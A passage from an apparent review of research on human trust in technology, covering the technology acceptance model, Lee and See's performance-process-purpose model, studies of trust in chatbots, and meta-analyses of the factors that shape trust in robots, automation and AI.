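They estimated the strength of each link as a path coefficient. The coefficient from usefulness to intention was 0.40, so if two shoppers differed by one standard deviation in perceived usefulness but gave the same ratings for trust and ease of use, the model would predict a difference of 0.40 standard deviations in their intention. The coefficients from trust to intention and from trust to usefulness were both 0.26.

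To find the total effect of trust, multiply the coefficients along each route and add the results:

- direct: trust → intention = 0.26
- indirect: trust → usefulness → intention = 0.26 × 0.40 = 0.10
- total: 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36

The correlation between trust and intention was 0.62, much higher than 0.36. In the model, the difference comes from causes that trust and intention share, such as a website's ease of use, which raises both.

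Gefen and colleagues measured intention by asking shoppers whether they were willing to give the shop their credit card details and other information. Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition would call that willingness trust, and Gefen and colleagues acknowledge the difference in terms. Under that definition, their direct path from trust to intention runs from perceived trustworthiness to trust, so it is weaker evidence about adoption than its label suggests.

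Gefen and colleagues also excluded trust in a technology from their definition, on the grounds that a technology has no integrity or benevolence. Researchers who apply the model to AI usually ask about trust in the AI itself, so they test a different claim from the original.

*Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce* (Pavlou, 2003) added trust and perceived risk to the technology acceptance model. In 2012, Ghazizadeh, Lee and Boyle extended the model to automation. Their automation acceptance model includes trust and the fit between the technology and the task. It also has a feedback loop in which trust affects use of the automation, and experience of using it changes the user's trust. For example, a driver who starts using adaptive cruise control because it seems useful may come to trust it after a month of smooth braking, and then use it in heavier traffic.

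### Where trust belongs in the model

Researchers have put trust in three different places:

- **Before usefulness:** trust → usefulness → intention. People find a system useful because they trust it.
- **Beside usefulness:** trust → intention ← usefulness. Each belief affects intention separately.
- **Between usefulness and intention:** usefulness → trust → intention. People trust a system because it is useful, and intend to use it because they trust it.

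Correlations can rule out the simplest versions. If trust were linked to intention only through its effect on usefulness, the correlation between trust and intention should equal the trust-usefulness correlation times the usefulness-intention correlation. For the online shoppers, that would be 0.57 × 0.72, or 0.41, well below the actual 0.62. If usefulness were linked to intention only through its effect on trust, the correlation between usefulness and intention should be 0.57 × 0.62, or 0.35, but it was 0.72. So trust and usefulness each seem to carry some information about intention that the other does not.

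Gefen and colleagues modeled trust as influencing usefulness, but correlations cannot establish the direction of that effect. If usefulness were modeled as influencing trust instead, the estimated direct effects of both on intention would stay the same, but trust would lose its indirect effect through usefulness, and its total effect would fall from 0.36 to 0.26. In a model containing only trust, usefulness and intention, with paths between all three, both directions fit any set of correlations equally well.

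An experiment could show whether trust affects perceived usefulness, usefulness affects trust, or both. Researchers could tell half the users of a chatbot that an independent audit had confirmed its privacy protections. If these users then rated the chatbot as more useful, that would indicate that trust affects perceived usefulness. The researchers could give other users a feature that saves time without making the answers more accurate, and measure whether their trust rises. If both effects appeared, a model in which the influence runs in only one direction would be wrong.

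### Voice assistants and generative AI

Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, put trust before usefulness. They first surveyed 312 students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Their model also included the students' attitude toward using an assistant, and it had no direct path from trust to intention. Trust reached intention by three routes:

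- through usefulness: 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.08
- through attitude: 0.23 × 0.62 = 0.14
- through usefulness and then attitude: 0.39 × 0.42 × 0.62 = 0.10

The total effect of trust on intention was 0.32. The model fitted well without a direct path between them, which suggests that trust had little connection with intention beyond its links through usefulness, ease of use and attitude. But the four trust questions covered data protection, privacy, the students' interests and whether authorities effectively controlled the companies. None covered whether the assistant gave correct answers, so the result provides little evidence about trust in its competence.

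Choung and colleagues then surveyed 640 US adults about "smart technologies" in general. This time they measured trust in the technology's character ("human-like trust") separately from trust in its competence ("functionality trust"). The total effect on intention was 0.36 for human-like trust and 0.42 for functionality trust. This small gap is weak evidence that competence matters more, because the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.75 and were tested in separate models.

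The correlations from these studies also show how much trust improves predictions of intention once usefulness is known. The percentages in the table are shares of the variation in intention.

| Sample | Kind of trust | Usefulness alone | Usefulness and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 online shoppers (Gefen and colleagues) | Trust in the shop | 52% | 58% |
| 312 students (Choung and colleagues) | Trust in voice assistants | 35% | 37% |
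| 640 US adults (Choung and colleagues) | Human-like trust | 58% | 60% |
| 640 US adults (Choung and colleagues) | Functionality trust | 58% | 62% |

Asking about trust as well as usefulness explains only two to six percentage points more of the variation in people's intention to use a system, so it improves prediction little. Trust may still be an important cause. If people find a system useful partly because they trust it, some of the variation that usefulness explains is due to trust. The surveys cannot establish whether trust affects perceived usefulness or the reverse, so they cannot establish how much trust contributes.

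Surveys on generative AI disagree about whether perceived usefulness comes before trust or after it. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a study of software developers, put usefulness first. The path from "functional value" to trust was weak, at 0.14, while the path from trust to intention was 0.49. The model had no direct path from functional value to intention, so the 0.49 may include some of the effect of usefulness. Iqbal and Khan (2026) surveyed 550 faculty members and put trust first. Faculty with more trust in AI-generated content expected better performance from the tools, found them easier to use and were more inclined to adopt them.

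*Researchers use ChatGPT in their writing mainly out of trust*, from the University of the Philippines, reports a survey of 564 researchers in 12 countries about using ChatGPT for research writing. Trusting beliefs and how well ChatGPT suited the task predicted researchers' intention to use it, while usefulness and ease of use had no significant effect.

The survey used a framework called "trust in specific technology", which usually covers whether a technology has the functions a person needs and whether it is helpful. If someone has already said that ChatGPT does what she needs and suits her task, asking whether it is useful adds little. When predictors overlap this much, a regression may attribute nearly all of the effect to one of them, so the survey doesn't show that researchers don't care whether ChatGPT is useful.

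Pooling studies makes the estimates more precise but doesn't establish which factor comes first. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), placed credibility before usefulness and ease of use in its model and found positive effects on both. If most of the original surveys share a weakness, their average will have it too. There are many such surveys. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) reports that a search of that year's literature, limited to one statistical technique, had returned 151 records by July.

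### One form, one sitting

In nearly all these surveys, the same person rates the supposed cause and the supposed effect on the same form. Someone who likes new gadgets, or is in a good mood, may give high ratings throughout. If this tendency accounts for 40% of the variation in each of two scores, the scores will correlate at 0.40 even if they have nothing else in common. That is as strong as the correlation between trust and intention among Choung's students.

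Similar questions make this worse. Davis's six usefulness questions had a reliability of 0.98, which implies that pairs of answers correlated at about 0.89 on average. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, advise keeping reliability below 0.95, or even 0.90, because higher values suggest the questions are redundant. Overlap between different scales is a more serious problem. In Choung's national survey, attitude and intention correlated at 0.85, so the strongest path in the model connects two things that respondents barely distinguished.

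Gefen and colleagues acknowledged that using one questionnaire could inflate their correlations, and that only theory supported their causal claims. Shoppers' belief that the shop had nothing to gain by cheating correlated at only 0.13 with ease of use, whereas a general tendency to give high ratings should have made every pair of scores correlate strongly. The model also fitted much worse when the researchers merged any two of its concepts. These results are evidence against a bias that affects all answers equally, but weaker evidence against one that mainly affects questions with an obvious good answer, such as those about trust and usefulness.

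Defenders can also point out that intentions predict later behaviour. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, gave 107 people a one-hour introduction to a system and asked whether they intended to use it. Their intentions correlated at 0.35 with use 14 weeks later, accounting for about 12% of the variation. When the researchers asked again at the end of the period, the correlation was 0.63, but by then people could base their answers on existing habits.

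Szajna's *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) compared beliefs and intentions about an email system with actual use 15 weeks later. The model predicted intentions well, but the results suggested that self-reported use may be a poor substitute for recorded use. They also suggested that adding experience could improve the model, which is consistent with the feedback loop that Ghazizadeh and colleagues proposed.

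Neither of these longer studies measured trust. Multiplying the total effect of trust on the shoppers' intentions (0.36) by the correlation between early intention and later use (0.35) gives a rough estimate of 0.13 for the effect of trust on later use. The two numbers come from different people and technologies, so the product is only an illustration, but it is close to the average correlation of 0.15 between trust and use that Patton found in studies of automation. The effect of trust on use may therefore be small even when surveys show a substantial effect on intentions.

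The choice of respondents also limits what the surveys can show about adoption. Gefen and colleagues excluded anyone who had never bought books or CDs online, and 96% of Choung's students had already used a voice assistant, so the surveys largely missed people who had stayed away through distrust. Even among Gefen's shoppers, average trust in a shop they had already bought from was 3.15 out of 7, below the neutral point.

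A better study would ask new chatbot users about trust and perceived usefulness every month and compare their answers with logs of their use. If trust in one month predicted a later change in perceived usefulness, that would support treating trust as a cause of perceived usefulness. If use in one month predicted a later change in trust, that would support the feedback loop. A single survey can't distinguish between these processes because both would produce the same correlation.

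### When people cannot refuse

The technology acceptance model explains voluntary use. If a hospital requires all its nurses to write their notes with an AI system, neither trust nor usefulness can predict which nurses use it, because they all do. A nurse who says she intends to use it next month may only be reporting the hospital's policy.

Trust may still greatly affect the quality of the notes. A nurse who distrusts the system may check every line against her own observations, while one who trusts it may sign the notes without reading them. Both count as full users, as would the distrustful bank analyst in Zuboff's study. In such workplaces, researchers could keep trust in the model but replace intention to use the system with behavior people can still choose, such as how often they check the output, correct it, or work around the system.

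People can also encounter AI in a product without choosing it. When a search engine puts an AI summary above its results, a person who came for the links has "used" the summary as soon as she reads it. She can still scroll past it, open the sources or switch to another search engine, and trust might help predict which she does. Asking whether she intends to use AI would not measure these differences.

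The original model fits the hospital manager who buys the note-writing system better than it fits the nurses. The manager can choose between products and must rely on a company's promises about accuracy and patient data, much as the students relied on an online bookshop. But she doesn't have to write notes with the system, so her view of its usefulness may differ from the nurses' view. A survey that averaged their answers would mix her decision to adopt the system with the nurses' decisions about how to work with it.

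## Lee and See's model of performance, process and purpose, 2004

The models described so far each explain part of the path from a person's experience of a machine to her use of it. Lee and See combined these parts in one model, which covers what people know about a machine, how that knowledge becomes trust, and how trust affects what they find out next. In outline:

information about the automation → beliefs → trust → intention → reliance → observation → new information

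Context affects every step of the model, not only the step from trust to reliance. Gossip and reputation influence a person's beliefs, and her propensity to trust influences how those beliefs affect her trust.

### What people can know about a machine

Performance information covers what the automation does and has done, including how reliable it is. Process information covers how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose information covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

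For example, a driver may use adaptive cruise control, which keeps her car at a set distance from the one ahead. A month of smooth braking gives her performance information. She has process information if she knows the system measures distance by radar, and purpose information if she has read in the manual that it is meant for motorways.

Lee and See took the terms performance, process and purpose from Lee and Moray's 1992 work and used them to sort the bases of trust in 14 earlier accounts. For example, they classed ability as performance, integrity as process and benevolence as purpose. Their text lists predictability under performance, but their table classes one earlier author's "predictability" as process, so a researcher who finds that predictability matters could count the result as evidence for either one.

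People also infer one kind of information from another. If the car leaves a longer gap in the rain, the driver may infer that it detects wet roads, and then that its designers cared more about safety than speed. In the other direction, if she knows they designed the system for motorways, she may infer that it tracks cars but not pedestrians, and expect it to miss a child on a crossing. Her trust will fall if the car does not behave as she inferred, or if two of her inferences conflict. Similarly, people lose trust in a manager especially fast when his actions contradict his stated intentions.

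These inferences help explain why trust that rests on one kind of information is fragile. A driver who knows only that the car has braked smoothly for a month loses her only reason to trust it if it brakes hard on an empty road. A driver who also knows that the radar can mistake a metal sign for a car can explain the braking and keep trusting the system where there are no such signs. Lee and See expected trust with several bases to be more stable for this reason, though the studies they cited for this claim were about trust between people. Stable trust can also be misplaced, because a driver with a ready explanation may use it to excuse a real defect.

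### Three routes from information to trust

Two people with the same information may trust a machine to different degrees, because they can process the information in different ways. Lee and See described three routes:

- **Analytic:** the person reasons from evidence, for instance by weighing how often the machine fails against what a failure would cost.
- **Analogical:** the person puts the machine in a familiar category or applies a rule, such as "this company's products are reliable". Reputation and gossip work this way.
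- **Affective:** the person has a feeling about the machine, which changes when it meets or violates her expectations.

Lee and See thought the analytic route better described how people should form trust than how they usually do, since few people have the time or knowledge for such calculations. An experiment on alarms illustrates the analogical route. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often they occurred counteracted this effect.

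In the model, feelings influence trust the most, and they affect reasoning more than reasoning affects them. Lee and See drew on a gambling experiment in which healthy participants showed a bodily stress response before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could say which ones were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse at the task. This is good evidence that feelings can guide decisions under risk, but it supports the claim about trust only indirectly, because the participants had no machine or partner to trust.

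In studies of displays, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less trustworthy. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Neither the photographs nor the pictures showed whether the article or the advice was accurate. Designers can also use appearance to improve users' judgement. In one experiment, a display used brightness to indicate each source's reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

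It is harder to show which route people took. A reader who trusts an article with a formal photograph of its author may feel reassured, classify the author as a professional, or reason that careful people take care over their photographs. All three would raise her rating, so the rating alone would not distinguish them.

### Trust that is right only on average

Lee and See distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Someone can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution.

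Suppose a machine inspects four kinds of bottle for cracks. For each kind, the table gives the share of cracks the machine finds and the share a worker trusts it to find.

| Bottle | Cracks the machine finds | Cracks the worker expects it to find |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 70% |
| Green | 80% | 67% |
| Brown | 50% | 63% |
| Frosted | 35% | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 65% |

Her average trust is exactly right, but her trust varies by only 10 points while the machine's capability varies by 60. If she can find 55% of cracks by eye and uses whichever method she trusts more, she will leave all four kinds of bottle to the machine. If each kind has the same number of cracks, the machine will catch 65% of them. With perfect resolution, she would inspect the brown and frosted bottles herself, and she and the machine would together catch 71%. A questionnaire that measured only her overall trust in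 the machine would not reveal the problem.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part or mode of a machine according to what it can do. The worker might trust the camera but not the arm that removes cracked bottles. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes with the machine's condition from moment to moment, so it falls when dust collects on the lens and recovers when someone wipes it off. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers lacked temporal specificity.

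### How a small difference grows

The model is a loop because people's reliance on automation determines what they observe. Operators, for example, could judge the pump controller only while it was running.

Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, have the same new controller, whose true capability is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both rate their own skill at 0.60, but Ana's trust in the controller starts at 0.62 and Ben's at 0.58. Each uses the controller only when trust exceeds self-confidence, and each shift of use closes a fifth of the remaining gap between trust and true capability. Ana switches the controller on, and after five shifts her trust has reached 0.74. Ben works by hand and learns nothing about the controller, so his trust stays at 0.58. The difference in their trust has grown from 0.04 to 0.16, and Ben's trust might even decline, as Lee and See suggested.

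If the controller's capability were only 0.40, Ana's trust would fall to 0.58 after one shift and she would join Ben in working by hand. So using the controller corrects excessive trust, but nothing in this example raises trust that is too low. The correction also depends on Ana noticing the faults. People monitor a machine less when they trust it more, so her trust could keep growing despite occasional failures.

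Operators in Lee and Moray's experiments tended toward fully automatic or fully manual control. This pattern fits the loop, but Gao and Lee's simulation produced a similar one from a threshold for switching. A lasting effect of early experience would be a clearer sign of the loop. Lee and See cited research in which people who found automation unreliable at first continued to trust and use it less after it improved.

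### Predictions and evidence

Besides lasting effects of early experience, the model leads to these predictions:

- Trust develops according to the information people have, in no fixed order.
- Trust that rests on several kinds of information survives a failure better than trust that rests on one.
- Displays and training that convey performance, process and purpose improve calibration, resolution and specificity.
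- Trust affects reliance most when a machine is too complex, or a situation too unusual, for people to work out what to do.

The pasteurizer experiments are relevant to the order in which trust develops and provide some evidence that people distinguish the model's kinds of information. In the 1992 experiment, participants rated their trust on separate scales. Changes in the plant's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault mainly affected the process ratings. As in Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust did not spread to independent controllers, which is a sign of functional specificity.

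People seem to lose less trust in a machine when they know how it fails, which is consistent with the model. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant error, which operators could compensate for. People also relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

Some studies found that trust fell sharply once reliability dropped below a certain level, but Lee and See reported estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for that level. The 90% came from research on handling faults in time-critical tasks, and the 70% from a study of drivers with a navigation aid. The difference makes sense, because a driver can tolerate a wrong traffic report more easily than an operator can tolerate a wrong response to an emergency. Lee and See concluded that no single level leads to distrust, because the timing and consequences of failures and people's expectations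 all matter. That is reasonable, but it means that designers cannot use the model to predict the level of reliability below which trust in a new system will collapse.

Most of these results come from laboratories. For a 2018 article in the journal Human Factors, Balfe and colleagues observed 21 experienced signallers at work in four British rail signalling centres. An automatic system set routes for trains according to the timetable, and the signallers could intervene whenever they disagreed with it. The system did not show them which route it would set next. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing, and the signallers then rated 19 statements about the system.

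The signallers who intervened least had more trust in the system than those who intervened most. They also felt they understood it better and found it more reliable and predictable. Ratings of its competence did not differ between the two groups. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more to trust than competence does in real, safety-critical work, which would make process information more important than the laboratory studies suggest.

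The signallers agreed about the system's competence, which may be why competence did not distinguish the groups. All of them thought the system performed well in normal running, and they generally thought it coped badly with disruption. Competence could therefore be essential to everyone's trust without explaining why one signaller trusted the system more than another. Their agreement is also a good example of resolution, since they adjusted their trust to the conditions.

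The comparison included only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Testing 19 statements against three kinds of activity makes 57 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance. Nine looked significant, but answers to similar statements overlap, so these are not nine separate findings. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because signallers who let the system run may come to understand it by watching it.

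### Is trust a folk concept?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized the kind of concept on which the model depends. Their main example was complacency, the idea that reliable automation makes people stop paying proper attention. They argued that such "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to study characteristics of performance and make fewer inferences about states of mind.

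The charge applies easily to trust. Someone might explain that a ship's officer failed to check a second instrument because he trusted the GPS too much. If the only evidence of his excessive trust is that he failed to check, the explanation only restates the failure.

Research on complacency gives the objection some support. People who monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks miss many of its failures, though they catch almost all of them when monitoring is their only task. Excessive trust might explain this, but Lee and See acknowledged that people might also be dividing their attention sensibly, given how rare failures are. They also cited a study that used a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency. High scorers detected more failures than low scorers (53.4% compared with 18.7%), so missing failures was not a sign of a high score.

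Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around her). They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can define each by how they measure it.

The reply is convincing for trust as an attitude. Researchers can ask operators how much they trust a controller before the operators decide whether to use it, then check whether the ratings predict the decision. The claim that trust affects reliance can therefore be refuted. Patton found that the ratings often predict the decision poorly, which weakens the case that trust is the right thing to measure.

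The 2004 model as a whole is more vulnerable to the objection than the ratings are. It allows trust to develop in any order and to collapse at any level of reliability. It also allows so many circumstances to affect whether trust leads to reliance that almost any result fits the model. The narrower prediction about trust with several bases is much easier to refute.

Later researchers moved partway toward what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role in explaining why people miss automation's failures. Researchers can study attention more directly than complacency. Others have stopped looking for one definition. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) compares the difficulty of defining automation failure with that of defining trust, and recommends accepting several definitions. This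 can work if each study specifies which one it uses, but it makes results harder to combine.

### From calibration to responsiveness

John Lee later revised the approach in a review with Erin Chiou. They argued that research on calibration treats people as supervisors who receive information, and neglects how people and increasingly capable machines influence each other. They wrote that designers should support an ongoing process of trusting as well as calibrating trust, and they used the term "responsivity" for the quality a machine needs to support that process.

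Chiou then worked with another researcher named Lee to make the idea measurable. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They propose judging a machine by five criteria:

- **Ability:** it has the resources for the task and warns people in time if it lacks them.
- **Human-centredness:** it anticipates what its partner needs and notices when she misses a signal.
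- **Collaboration:** it makes clear who is doing what and takes initiative when that is appropriate.
- **Contextualization:** it monitors its surroundings and interprets changes in them.
- **Prioritization:** it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with its partner's own.

In the rail system, a designer following the 2004 model might show signallers the next route and the reason for it. A responsive system would also exchange information with signallers in both directions, for example by prompting a signaller to comment on a route she had often overruled, or warning her before a disruption it could not handle.

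Prioritization could make trust harder to gain. If a signaller wants to hold a train for her own convenience and the system refuses because of delays elsewhere, the system is being responsive by this definition, but she may trust it less. Trust would depend heavily on whether the goals are really shared.

Chiou and Lee acknowledge the criticism that the relational approach needs clearer measures. They compiled 15 issues that could affect trust, grouped them under the five criteria, and began checking them against 315 highly relevant articles out of 2,981. They found substantial support for all five criteria, but this is a weak test because almost any desirable quality of a partner will have some support in the literature. Jessica Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) presented a stronger test in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*. The test uses a testbed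 called MASTOPIA to assess an instrument built around responsivity.

Trust in a responsive system still needs to be calibrated. A chatbot may adapt to a user's style, remember her goals and respond gracefully to objections while giving her wrong legal advice. When she decides whether to act on that advice, her trust in it needs to match its accuracy.

### What users can learn about a language model

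Users of a language model can get all three kinds of information, but each is less dependable than it was for a pump. Information about performance comes mostly from earlier answers, including some with errors that users cannot see. Information about process can come from the reasoning that some chatbots display before an answer. Information about purpose can come from developers' published statements of how they intend their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

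Lee and See advised designers to reveal a machine's intermediate results in a form operators can understand. For a pump, these results are measurements of what the pump is doing. The reasoning that an AI model displays resembles them, but it is more text that the model has generated, and it may not describe everything that produced the answer. Users can check whether the argument is sound, but they cannot tell from reading it whether the model reached its answer that way.

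In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Some said that fuller explanations or consistent answers made them more willing to trust it, so they were inferring performance from apparent signs of process. Inconsistency is a useful warning, but an answer can be wrong without it. In the materials for a follow-up experiment, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

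*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that users often rely on how plausible an explanation seems rather than on whether it is correct. Its experiment varied both the errors in a model's reasoning and the confidence of its tone, to find out which of the two affects trust. This is a sensible way to separate the analytic route from the others, because a confident tone adds no evidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study that gave some participants a model's full reasoning and others a summary, then asked whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. A "yes" shows only that participants felt they understood, and in Lee and See's model the difference between feeling that and actually understanding is the difference between trust and well-calibrated trust.

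Sources let users check an answer outside the model. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), controlled studies have found that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they barely support the claim. A citation's presence probably raises trust by analogy, since readers associate references with careful scholarship. Opening and reading the source is the analytic route, which takes more effort.

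*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets out the claims in a model's answers about research papers alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that some participants may have trusted the interface while becoming more sceptical of the model. That would be an example of functional specificity, which a single question about trust in "the system" would not have detected. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change in reliance.

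Users can learn from a developer's statement of intended behaviour whether a chatbot is supposed to express political opinions, for example, or to put a company's instructions ahead of theirs, but not whether training achieved these aims. They also have to find the statement and believe it. An admission that a chatbot is trying to change users' minds is more credible than a promise to serve their interests, because they would expect that promise from any company, while the admission does not benefit the company.

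*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested such an admission with 1,500 people who discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Before the chat, some saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and others saw a notice about its persuasive intent. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The label could add little to what people already knew, since 98% of those who saw neither message also recognized that they had talked to a chatbot, but the intent was harder to infer from the conversation.

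Afterwards, 79% of those who had seen the short notice about intent remembered it, compared with 98% for the AI label. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, because 30% of the people who had seen no label said they had seen one. Fewer people would presumably remember a long policy document on a company's website.

Information about purpose can also change beliefs about performance, as the model predicts. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants received advice from a manipulative chatbot, and some used an interface that exposed its tactics. Those participants trusted its good intentions less than the control group did (an average rating of 3.51 versus 5.02, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations). They also rated it less reliable, by 0.78 standard deviations, and intended to rely on its advice less, by 0.52. They may have inferred that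 a chatbot with bad intentions gives bad advice. But seeing the tactics also gave them a direct reason to doubt the advice, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of purpose.

By the end of the study, after a debriefing, both groups trusted AI in general less than before. Their trust had low functional specificity, since one manipulative chatbot affected their opinion of AI as a whole, whereas the pasteurizer operators had blamed a faulty pump without losing trust in the rest of the plant. Perhaps this is because a pump is visibly separate from a heater, while most people have little idea how one chatbot differs from another.

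## Meta-analyses of what trust depends on, from 2011

In each of the models, trust depends on factors such as a machine's reliability or a user's propensity to trust. Much of the evidence comes from single experiments, some with only a dozen participants. Since 2011, several groups have pooled many such studies in meta-analyses of trust in robots, automation and AI. Most sort the influences on trust into three categories: the person, the machine and the surroundings, which include the task and the team.

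### How researchers combine studies

Researchers first convert every result to a common scale. Surveys usually report correlations, which are already comparable. Experiments usually report the difference in average trust between two groups. Researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group. If people rate their trust in a reliable robot at 60 out of 100 on average and in an unreliable one at 50, and the standard deviation is 20, the standardized difference is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

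The next step is to average the results, giving larger studies more weight. Suppose a study of 40 people finds a correlation of 0.50 between a robot's reliability and trust, and a study of 160 people finds 0.20. Weighted by the number of people, the pooled correlation is:

(40 × 0.50 + 160 × 0.20) ÷ 200 = 0.26

This calculation uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that both studies estimate the same true correlation and differ only by chance. A random-effects model allows the true correlation to vary between studies, perhaps because one used a surgical robot and the other a vacuum cleaner. The pooled figure then estimates the average of the true correlations, and its margin of error is usually wider.

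### Performance first, on thin evidence

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) had a practical reason to study what trust depends on in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. The combat robot SWORD was sent to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions made it move unexpectedly. By contrast, a bomb disposal unit gave its robot promotions and Purple Hearts.

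Hancock and colleagues found 29 studies of trust in robots. Ten provided 69 usable correlations, and 11 provided 47 usable experimental effects. Trust correlated at 0.24 with factors related to the robot, but at only 0.11 with factors related to the surroundings and 0.09 with those related to the person. Among the robot factors, performance (such as reliability and false alarms) correlated with trust at 0.34, while attributes such as the robot's personality, closeness and resemblance to a human correlated at 0.03. They concluded that performance had the greatest influence on trust, which agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that operators judged the pasteurizer's pump mainly by its competence.

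There was little experimental evidence for this ranking. The effect of performance, a standardized difference of 0.71, came from only two studies, though they agreed closely. The effect of personal factors, −0.02, also came from two studies, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. Those average −0.02 only if the first study has about 97% of the weight, which would leave the second with about seven of the 202 participants, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Two studies cannot show that personal factors are unimportant, and Hancock and colleagues warned against that conclusion.

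The correlation of 0.34 between performance and trust is an average from five studies whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.66, nearly twice the average. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.43, reflects only the chance error within studies. An interval that also allowed for the differences between studies would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. In 2011 it was reasonable to guess that performance mattered most, but the data were not enough to establish this.

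### From robots to AI

Schaefer and colleagues extended the analysis to all kinds of automation in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). Machine factors still had the larger effect, but in experiments the effect of personal factors was now almost as large (0.49 compared with 0.53). In correlational studies the gap remained wide (0.16 compared with 0.41). There were too few results on the surroundings to pool.

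The literature on robots also grew. In 2021, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues expanded the original robot analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) included 44 effects of social cues on trust, almost as many as the 47 experimental effects of every kind available in 2011.

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues analyzed data from 65 articles on trust in AI, including chatbots, and found that all three categories significantly predicted trust. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) contrasts this with the 2011 finding that people and surroundings had minimal influence. But a small effect can become statistically significant when more studies are included, so the change does not show that personal factors now matter more.

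*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Singapore, reports a separate correlation for each factor and corrects the correlations for measurement error. The correction makes them slightly larger, because imprecise questions weaken correlations. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pools studies of one machine factor, how well an AI system's decisions can be explained.

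| Meta-analysis | Trustee | Studies (effects) | Measure | Person | Machine | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, 2011 | Robots | 10 (69) | Correlation | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2011 | Robots | 11 (47) | Difference | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Schaefer and colleagues | Automation | 16 (63) | Correlation | 0.16 | 0.41 | Too few |
| Schaefer and colleagues | Automation | 30 (164) | Difference | 0.49 | 0.53 | Too few |
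| Kaplan and colleagues | AI | 65 articles | Both | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Yu | AI | 120 (592) | Correlation | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| Atf and Lewis | AI | 90 | Correlation | – | 0.20 (explanations) | – |

The ranges for Yu run from the weakest factor in each category to the strongest.

### How much performance matters

In Yu's larger collection of studies, performance no longer had the strongest correlation with trust. Its correlation was 0.24, about the same as transparency (0.26) and slightly below anthropomorphism (0.32), though the confidence intervals for performance and anthropomorphism overlap, so anthropomorphism may not matter more. Yu's results show that the wide gap found in 2011 between a robot's performance and its attributes does not hold for AI in general.

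Yu's performance category includes both an AI system's accuracy and how useful people think the system is. As with the surveys of technology adoption, someone who likes a system may rate it as both useful and trustworthy. The same could be true of anthropomorphism, which Yu defines as a user's perception that an AI has human qualities. The correlation between performance and trust was 0.36 in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experimental ones. The experimental figure corresponds to a standardized difference of about 0.30, less than half the 0.71 from 2011. The difference between the two designs was not statistically significant for performance, but it was for the quality of interaction with the AI, where the correlation was 0.42 in correlational studies and 0.09 in experimental ones.

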